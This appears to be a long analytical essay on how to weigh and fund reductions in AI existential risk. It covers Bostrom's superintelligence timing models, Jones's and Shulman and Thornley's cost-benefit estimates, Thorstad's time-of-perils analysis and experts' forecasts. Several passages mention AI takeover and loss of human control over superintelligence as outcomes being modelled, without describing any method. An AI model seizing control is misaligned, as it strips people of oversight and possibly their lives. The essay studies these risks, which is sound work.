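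Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who might die at once from the operation but will die of the disease without it. People who fear superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette instead, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them.

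Bostrom has long held a version of this view. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, includes the point that the person-affecting perspective favours speed. The new paper adds the arithmetic and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds, so its analysis doesn't depend on whether AI successors would be happy.

### Forty years against 1,400

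In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average (life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30, rounded). Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

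Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *p* > 0.029, so *p* must be below about 97.1%. Each person risks 40 years for a chance to gain 1,360 more, which is a good bet on average unless the odds against success are worse than 34 to 1.

The result depends far more on *L* than on *p*. Bostrom can accept almost any probability of catastrophe that pessimists propose because, on his accounting, a catastrophe takes only 40 years from each person compared with never building superintelligence. The result also depends on how much life success would add. If it added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would fall to 33%.

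Here, *p* is the chance that everyone dies, not the chance of an AI takeover. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence might be even higher, plausibly 100%, because such a system might leave many people alive.

### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, and waiting might make it safer. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk shrink by a fixed fraction each year. That fraction is a form of tractability, the *f* for one year of delay. The drawback of waiting is that people keep dying of other causes.

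Write *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1 ÷ 1,400), *p*₀ for the risk of launching today and *r* for the speed at which the risk decays. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105. A person's expected remaining years, with a launch after *t* years, are

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

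The first term is the years they can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400. This total is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is worth it only until the risk reaches about 19%. At that point, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and they would have had an 81% chance of surviving a launch, so the delay would reduce people's average chance of survival by about the same amount.

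| Risk falls by | Launch once risk is | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% a year | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% a year | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand cell. A reader who re-ran the model for the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found that this was a misprint.)

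Safety progress favours an early launch if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace.

But the model probably overstates the harm of waiting. A constant death rate of 2.5% means 200 million deaths in the first year, but the real figure is 62 million, or about 0.8% of people, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the launch point from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait then grows from eight months to about 11 years, though it would be somewhat shorter in practice because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. This correction doesn't change the 97% threshold, since people now alive still have an average of 40 years left,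 but it greatly affects the choice between a short pause and a long one.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the one before. The thresholds in the second column follow from his formulas and apply to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| What the model counts | Now-or-never threshold | Wait at 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait at 50%, falling 10% | Wait at 50%, falling 1% |
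|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after success is also twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Extra life also has diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further off it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years that people already expect are worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the life people would be risking, and the threshold for acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year.

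The third row assumes that life after success is twice as good as life now, which makes the best launch date earlier. Once life after success is good enough, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the best date, because the date then depends mainly on people's chance of living long enough to enjoy it. Discounting can also switch from favouring a later launch to favouring an earlier one, because an impatient person wants a much better life to start soon.

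The last refinement accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom raises the discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical value in studies by health economists, so twice as much life is worth only 1.67 times as much. The studies' values range from about 0.65 to 0.85, and Bostrom finds that varying the exponent within this range doesn't change the general pattern of results.

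Even this more cautious version accepts high risk. In the three cases in the table, the risk at launch is 18%, 21% and 48%.

### Fast to the capability, then a short pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research just after someone builds a system that could become superintelligent and before anyone deploys it widely. Before such a system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and hope the lessons carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research.

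In Bostrom's scenarios, once the capability for superintelligence is reached, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years remove nearly half the risk, while the next five, at 5% a year, remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause before launch is usually between a few months and a few years. One example assumes that the capability is five years away by default, that safety improves by 5% a year until then, and that a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the decision-maker could speed up development, the best plan would be to reach the capability immediately and launch 1.3 years later.

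Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan is sensible if there really will be such a burst of progress, but the length of the pause is almost an assumption. The best waits repeatedly come out at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, exactly the points at which he assumed progress would slow down. Nobody has measured those rates of progress. If the early burst took five years instead of one, the recommended pause would presumably be much longer.

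Another version of the model adds safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than to set a date in advance. The tests in the model are too crude to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, which may be too short for even the pauses that are optimal in his own model. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work into secret military programmes, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

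### The old and the young

The best launch date for the average person isn't the best for everyone. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. If only years of life count, they lose almost nothing by waiting, and should want to wait for as long as safety keeps improving and they stay young. If an 80-year-old has a 6% chance of dying each year and the risk from superintelligence falls by 10% a year, the same formula implies that they should want to launch once that risk reaches 36%.

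Bostrom responds to this conflict by considering priority to the worse off, the view that a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them would not live to see a later one. Priority to the worse off therefore favours an earlier date than the models above do.

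It could favour a later one if a life is complete at about 70. Dying at 20 would then be a disaster and dying at 85 no great loss, so the young would have the stronger claim. Bostrom thinks this idea confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence that they would gamble their grandchildren's lives to extend them. Bostrom replies that young people also have parents and grandparents they want to save, and guesses that the two kinds of concern roughly cancel.

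### Jones on wealth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but started from economic growth. In Bostrom's summary of the model, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value, and the planner should accept far more total risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

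An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and AI would make everyone ten times richer if it didn't kill them. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, this might add 2.3 units a year. People should then accept a risk of up to 28%, since 72% of 8.3 is about 6. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the same wealth adds 0.9 units and the acceptable risk is 13%. Even unlimited wealth would add only one unit in that case, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above about 14%.

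If AI also doubles the length of people's lives, the acceptable risk rises to 64% in the first case and 57% in the second. The assumed value of wealth now makes much less difference, because people can use extra years even when they have little use for extra money. Bostrom's thresholds are so high because they depend on a forecast that AI will make people live much longer. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives has much less reason to take the risk.

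### Adding the people who come later

Bostrom's models give no weight to anyone not yet alive. To see how much this matters, suppose that 10^14 more people will live if humanity survives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, and that each will live for 70 years. Suppose also that superintelligence would make no difference to these people, except that a failed launch would prevent them from existing. They add 7 × 10^15 years of life to each side of the comparison, and launching now beats never launching if

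(1 − *p*) × (1,400 × 8 billion + 7 × 10^15) > 40 × 8 billion + 7 × 10^15

The threshold falls from 97% to about 0.16%. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future people, it is about one in six trillion.

A total utilitarian need not oppose superintelligence forever. If success doubled the value of all those later lives, the threshold would return to about 50%. But a total utilitarian has more reason to wait for the risk to fall. On this view, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first, since people who die in the meantime will be replaced by others. If that chance is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.9%. Starting from 20%, the wait is 29 years instead of eight months. If the other dangers amount to 1% a year, the wait is about eight years.

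In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed AI risk against other dangers and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles, and worried that better safety techniques might tempt them to deploy AGI.

Caring even a little about later generations changes Bostrom's answer. The reader who found the misprint in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculated how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect to live another 1,008 years. Launching immediately was no longer the best choice in any case in the basic model, and every wait grew by at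 least four years.

### Objections and Bostrom's answers

Most critics objected to the premise that only people now alive count. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared it to the outlook of a sociopath who will kill anyone to reach a goal. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably gone extinct. He also thought that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they otherwise lived out their lives happily.

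Bostrom answered that he would not argue that this is "the correct stance", or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be one component of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations, so a model that counts only people now alive describes their behaviour better than one that counts everybody equally. That may be true, but Habryka's point was that a government can take a position between those two, caring less about future people than about its voters but still too much to risk there being none.

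In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, calls the disclaimers "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless advice and then say he was only exploring a perspective. He also objects that Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave the one that includes future generations for later, though that chance may never come. The paper's wording partly supports him, since its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. But philosophers often explore views they don't fully hold, and the paper's subtitle states the restriction.

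Other objections apply even if we count only the living. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that people want things that a sum of healthy years omits, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed, but he thought that AI could make the world easier to understand, and that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. But people now alive have that wish, so a person-affecting view based on what people want has to include it.

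The surgery analogy also raises the question of consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a launch would affect eight billion people at once. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom told Kulveit that one can analyse the trade-offs without settling who ought to decide, just as a doctor might for a patient. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it leaves open what should happen if people see the analysis and still say no. That seems likely, since most Americans already think that AI is developing too fast.

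One reader tested the model with a different deal, in which superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a lifespan of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is then 42 years, so the deal is acceptable under the simple model. Most people would find it monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because 240 million survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable. He also thought there could be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the totals are the same.

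The benefits may not reach everyone either. If only 3% of people got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average after a successful launch would be 81 years and the threshold about 50%. For the other 97%, any risk would be too high. Several readers feared a worse outcome, in which whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. A longer life would then not be a benefit, and the model doesn't include outcomes worse than death.

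Superintelligence may also not be the only way to live much longer. Another reader objected that Bostrom shows how a medical breakthrough would change the best date but doesn't estimate how likely one is in the next few decades. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that longevity research has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for freezing. In his example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI, and fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait today.

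## How much governments should spend: cost-benefit models of AI risk

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether to build a crash barrier. They base the price on what people will pay. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people about such choices, or by looking at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work and how much people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms.

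With this price, a government can convert probability and badness into dollars while counting only its own living citizens. To decide how much to spend, it also needs to know how much the money would reduce the risk.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) follows Charles Jones's earlier work on how much AI risk people should accept. It starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a life is worth $10 million, each American should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to remove the danger, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

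In the model, people live with the danger for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. During those years they spend a share *s* of GDP on safety and consume the rest. The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar buys as much wellbeing through safety as it costs in lost consumption. That happens when

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. They correspond to *p*, *L* and a version of *f* for small changes in effort. Jones starts with values meant to be cautious. Consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so *V* is about 180. If the risk is 1% and *η* is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend about that share of GDP.

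The full model also includes a curve for how the risk falls as spending rises. Jones assumes that half of the risk cannot be removed at any price, and that each full year's GDP spent would halve whatever remains of the other half. With these baseline values, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

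| Assumption | Best spending (share of GDP each year) | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 33% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 22% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 40% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 7% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 61% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 7% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 43% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 22% |
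| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 38% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 22% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 38% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 44% |

Halving the risk and halving the value of a life have the same effect on recommended spending, because only their product matters. But recommended spending falls both if safety work is much less effective than the baseline, because it isn't worth buying, and if it is much more effective, because less of it is enough. A small recommended budget could therefore mean either that the problem is hopeless or that it is cheap to fix.

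The best amount to spend is sometimes zero, because even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's model this happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, if only a tenth of it is removable, or if spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable part. Jones also drew the assumptions at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best spending was zero in 33% of these runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65%, and it averaged 8.1% of GDP across all runs. The average rose to 20.7% when Jones allowed risks of up to 10%. Neither average is necessarily the best budget for a government, which has to choose one without knowing which run is right.

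In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

But by Jones's own figures, the baseline plan seems to cost about four times what it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. After ten years and some discounting, the model values a remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only 0.4 years. (The model treats GDP and consumption as equal.) The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, since the share *s* applies to ten years of income while *V* is a multiple of one year's consumption. If *V* were in ten-year units, it would be 18 and the first estimate would be 0.18% of GDP instead of 1.8%.

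With matching units, the optimal spending in the baseline case is zero, and it stays at zero until the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, it is about 8% of GDP a year. The model can still justify very large budgets, but not at the 1% risk that Jones considers sufficient, unless safety work is more effective than the baseline assumes. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade pays for itself if it removes at least 8% of a 1% risk, or 1.6% of a 5% risk. On Jones's baseline curve, it removes a little over 3% of the risk.

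*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid the danger, even at the low probabilities associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". However, the 10% is what people should pay to remove the risk with certainty, so *f* is 100% by assumption. The estimate therefore doesn't show that spending this much is worthwhile if it would reduce the risk only slightly.

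### A cheaper package of measures

Shulman and Thornley use a simpler calculation that leads to a smaller budget. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think the usual argument from future generations could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, a policy no democratic government could keep up.

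They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI over the next century, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

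Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
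- Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion. The package therefore passes the test without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born.

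The package passes by a modest margin. If only living Americans are counted, it fails the cost-benefit test if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. But Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make the test hard to pass. Their best guess is that the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points. With that reduction, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

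Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of spending, of which roughly $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19. Their argument therefore gives governments almost no evidence about whether spending on AI works.

Ord's figure implies that AI has about a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe in the decade. At the same prices, $10 billion is worth spending if it removes about 0.15% of that risk. Many people who doubt that safety research can do much would still expect it to achieve so small a reduction. But it doesn't follow that the next $300 billion would achieve the reduction needed to justify it, which is thirty times larger.

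### Does counting the future help?

Adding future generations to these sums seems bound to make the case for spending overwhelming. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows why it might not. In its simple model, with the same value *v* and extinction risk *r* in every century, the risk cancels out of the value of reducing it. To see why, start with what humanity gains by reaching the next century, which is *v* for that century, then a 1 − *r* chance of another *v*, and so on:

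*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v* ÷ *r*

The chance of reaching the next century is 1 − *r*. An effort that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises it to 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*, which is an increase of *f* × *r*. Multiplying that increase by what lies beyond gives

value of the effort = *f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Thorstad tried several assumptions that would make the effort more valuable. If the value of each century grows as *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, the effort is worth *f* × *v* ÷ *r*. Removing a tenth of the risk is then worth 50 present centuries if *r* is 0.2%, but only half a century if *r* is 20%, so greater pessimism about the risk lowers the effort's value. Even an effort that removed 90% of the risk in every future century would be worth only 45 centuries at a risk of 20%.

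Even a single century contains many lives. Greaves and MacAskill assumed ten billion lives a century in their restricted estimate, and thought $1 billion could remove 1% of the risk from AI. On Thorstad's model that is worth 100 million lives, at $10 each. The money would do as much good as bednets, at $4,500 a life, if it removed only about 0.002% of the risk. (This calculation, like total utilitarianism, treats creating a life as equal to saving one.) So the cancelling removes the astronomical numbers, but reducing AI risk may still be a priority, depending almost entirely on *f*.

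The usual reply is that the danger is temporary, which is called the time of perils hypothesis. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and then drops.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
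| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk this century is worth a great deal only if the dangerous period ends soon and the risk then becomes very low. If the period is long, the effort is worth much less, because humanity probably won't survive it whatever anyone does this century.

Wealth and technology might end the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster development can lower total risk because it brings safety technology sooner and makes people rich enough to want to pay for it. Thorstad doubts an earlier version of this argument because it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the danger from AI comes from technology, and because it assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser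 and more united. Thorstad replies that the risk would have to fall by far more than a factor of twenty, while uniting the world would give each large country at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, since the largest already contain much of the world's population.

AI itself might also end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but does not pursue it. It is probably the most important possibility for AI risk, because whether there is a takeover and whether the danger ends for good could both depend on what the same few systems do.

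The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks the hypothesis doesn't need to be likely to matter. Suppose we give a 1% chance to the table's 160-century case and otherwise expect the risk to stay constant. The effort is then worth about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times its value under constant risk. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that the 1% needs an argument too. The hypothesis requires the risk to be high now, to fall ten-thousandfold or more within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million years. If the chance of all that is one in 100,000, the hypothesis adds almost nothing to the value of the effort. Yetter-Chappell replied that he was only explaining how expected value works, and that calling the evidence "inconclusive", as Thorstad had, doesn't show that the chance is negligible. He is right, but this doesn't establish what the probability is.

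None of this affects the package of measures against catastrophes or Jones's baseline, since neither depends on the value of the far future. A government that answers to living voters can ignore the dispute, but it still needs an estimate of *f*.

### Where the figures for effectiveness come from

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which an AI company divides its computing power among safety research, research on stronger AI, and paying customers. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Giving more computing power to safety lowers it to 51%, but reduces the services customers receive by 11.5% over the 18 months in which AI becomes superhuman.

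The drop from 75% to 51% follows from an assumption about how productive safety research is. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that strict safety rules could lower the risk to 40%. Gan interpreted those rules as a 12-month pause, then set the productivity of safety research so that such a pause would lower the risk to 40%. Gan says the numbers "are not estimates". The model is useful for working out who should give up computing power and when, but someone who thinks a pause would achieve little has no reason to believe the 51%.

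Other figures for effectiveness are just as weakly supported. In the table, the share for Jones is the baseline curve's value for one year of US GDP, and the share for Shulman and Thornley is 0.1 percentage points divided by 1.85%.

| Source | Effort | Share of the risk removed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | $1 billion | 1% | A lower bound they found plausible |
| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion, mostly on pandemics | 5% | Their judgement |
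| Jones | A year's GDP, about $29 trillion | 25% | Assumption |
| Gan | A 12-month pause | 47% | A forecasting group's judgement |
| Saeri and colleagues | "Pragmatic mitigations" of dangerous capabilities, at no stated cost | 44% | Average of experts' answers |

Shulman and Thornley explain their judgement by asking readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ in every respect we are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence, because a reader who doubts the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk will also doubt the one-in-a-thousand figure.

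The first three rows also give very different estimates of how much risk a dollar removes. On Jones's curve, the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk, roughly 800 times less than Greaves and MacAskill thought. Some difference is reasonable, since Greaves and MacAskill had in mind a small, carefully targeted sum and Jones was describing spending on the scale of a world war. But switching from one figure to the other, even by accident, changes the estimated value of AI safety work far more than switching from a 2% risk to a 50% risk.

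Better evidence will be hard to get. Researchers can test bednets by giving them to some villages and not others, then counting deaths, but *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates randomised trials of such interventions as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. It recommends estimating intermediate results instead, with rough checks that the answer is sensible. For instance, a funder might count how many dangerous faults a safety test catches, but would still have to guess how much each fault contributes to the chance of extinction.

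### Is tractability confined to a hundredfold range?

If nobody can measure *f*, it would help to know how wrong a guess could be. Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that tractability rarely varies enough to outweigh a very large difference in importance. Kwa assumes that doubling the resources spent on a problem typically solves 10% of it. A problem ten times more tractable would be completely solved after one doubling, which is rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to be a tenth solved. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that even on very hard problems, such as starting a colony on Mars.

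The argument assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem. This is a natural guess for someone who has no idea how hard a problem is. If the effort required is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten doublings, the next doubling has a 10% chance of being enough. For that chance to be only 1%, the effort required would have to be equally likely to fall in any of the next hundred doublings, the last of which would take about 10^30 times today's effort.

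If returns to spending are logarithmic, the best amount to spend is never zero, because the first doublings cost so little. A 1% chance of losing 330 million American lives, valued at $10 million each, is an expected loss of $33 trillion. If every doubling of spending removes 1% of the risk, each one is worth $330 billion, and the government should keep doubling until the next one costs more than that. Even at the median sceptical forecaster's estimate of 0.12%, each doubling is worth about $40 billion. The cases in which Jones recommends spending nothing therefore depend on the shape of Jones's curve, on which the first dollar is only slightly more effective than the next.

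Kwa lists exceptions, and AI risk may be one of them. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel or teleportation because they had no way to attack those problems. A commenter on Kwa's post recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no promising way to attack the core problem of AI risk. If that is right, doubling the research might remove 0.01% of the risk instead of 1%, and be worth $3.3 billion instead of $330 billion. Another commenter estimated that alignment researchers had spent at least 100,000 hours without agreeing on a solution. That is some evidence that the problem is hard, but 20 people working part-time for five years would put in as many hours, and many solvable problems have taken longer.

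Returns could also start low and then rise. One reader gave the example of a Covid-19 vaccine, where doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a great deal. If making superintelligence safe is like that, small grants will look useless even if a huge government programme might work. There may also be nowhere to spend the money at first. Another reader had looked for organisations that help people adapt to extreme heat and found none to fund.

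AI risk also has a deadline, unlike a colony on Mars. Ten doublings spread over fifty years might solve a problem that the same money could not solve in three years, because new researchers need training and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. A forecaster who expects superintelligence soon should therefore be less confident that *f* lies within Kwa's range, at least for work that takes a long time.

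The hundredfold range also leaves out efforts that backfire. A commenter cited Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, as saying that almost all the AI interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. For such a project, *f* could equally be 2% or −2%, so doubling the budget without knowing the sign would achieve nothing on average. A government would then gain more from learning which projects help than from learning whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

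## Ban, research or resilience: disputes about what would reduce the risk

Forecasts of catastrophe are usually based on the countermeasures the forecaster expects. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, including a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that people built. When a reader asked what the 15% would be if the world made no effort to avoid such a takeover, he said about 50%.

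Christiano therefore expected effort to remove 35 of the 50 percentage points, or 70% of the risk. That reduction includes the effect of everyone's work, even what companies would do anyway to sell a good product, so it gives little indication of what the next $1 billion would add. More money might barely reduce the remaining 15 points if easy fixes account for most of the 35, but it might reduce them a lot if the most useful work hasn't started yet.

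A low probability can be a sign that people are handling a problem well. Suppose two technologies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and that without safety work the chance would still be 1% for the first but 60% for the second. A government could safely cut the safety budget only for the first, but it couldn't tell the two apart from the forecasts alone.

Christiano warned that "no effort" is hard to define, because companies take some precautions voluntarily and it isn't clear which ones to exclude. The Harvard survey's assumption that companies proceed largely unimpeded is a little clearer, since it rules out most outside interference but not the companies' own safety work.

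His recent warnings are also conditional. In September 2026 he wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently "without more robust alignment", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In November, Wells reports, he hoped governments would slow AI down and so bring the risk of a takeover within three years below 50%, but said it would remain "exceptionally high" even then. He evidently thinks slowing AI down would reduce the risk, but "exceptionally high" is too vague to give a value for *f*.

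### LeCun's near-zero and Yampolskiy's 99.99%

The most extreme estimates also depend on what people will do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

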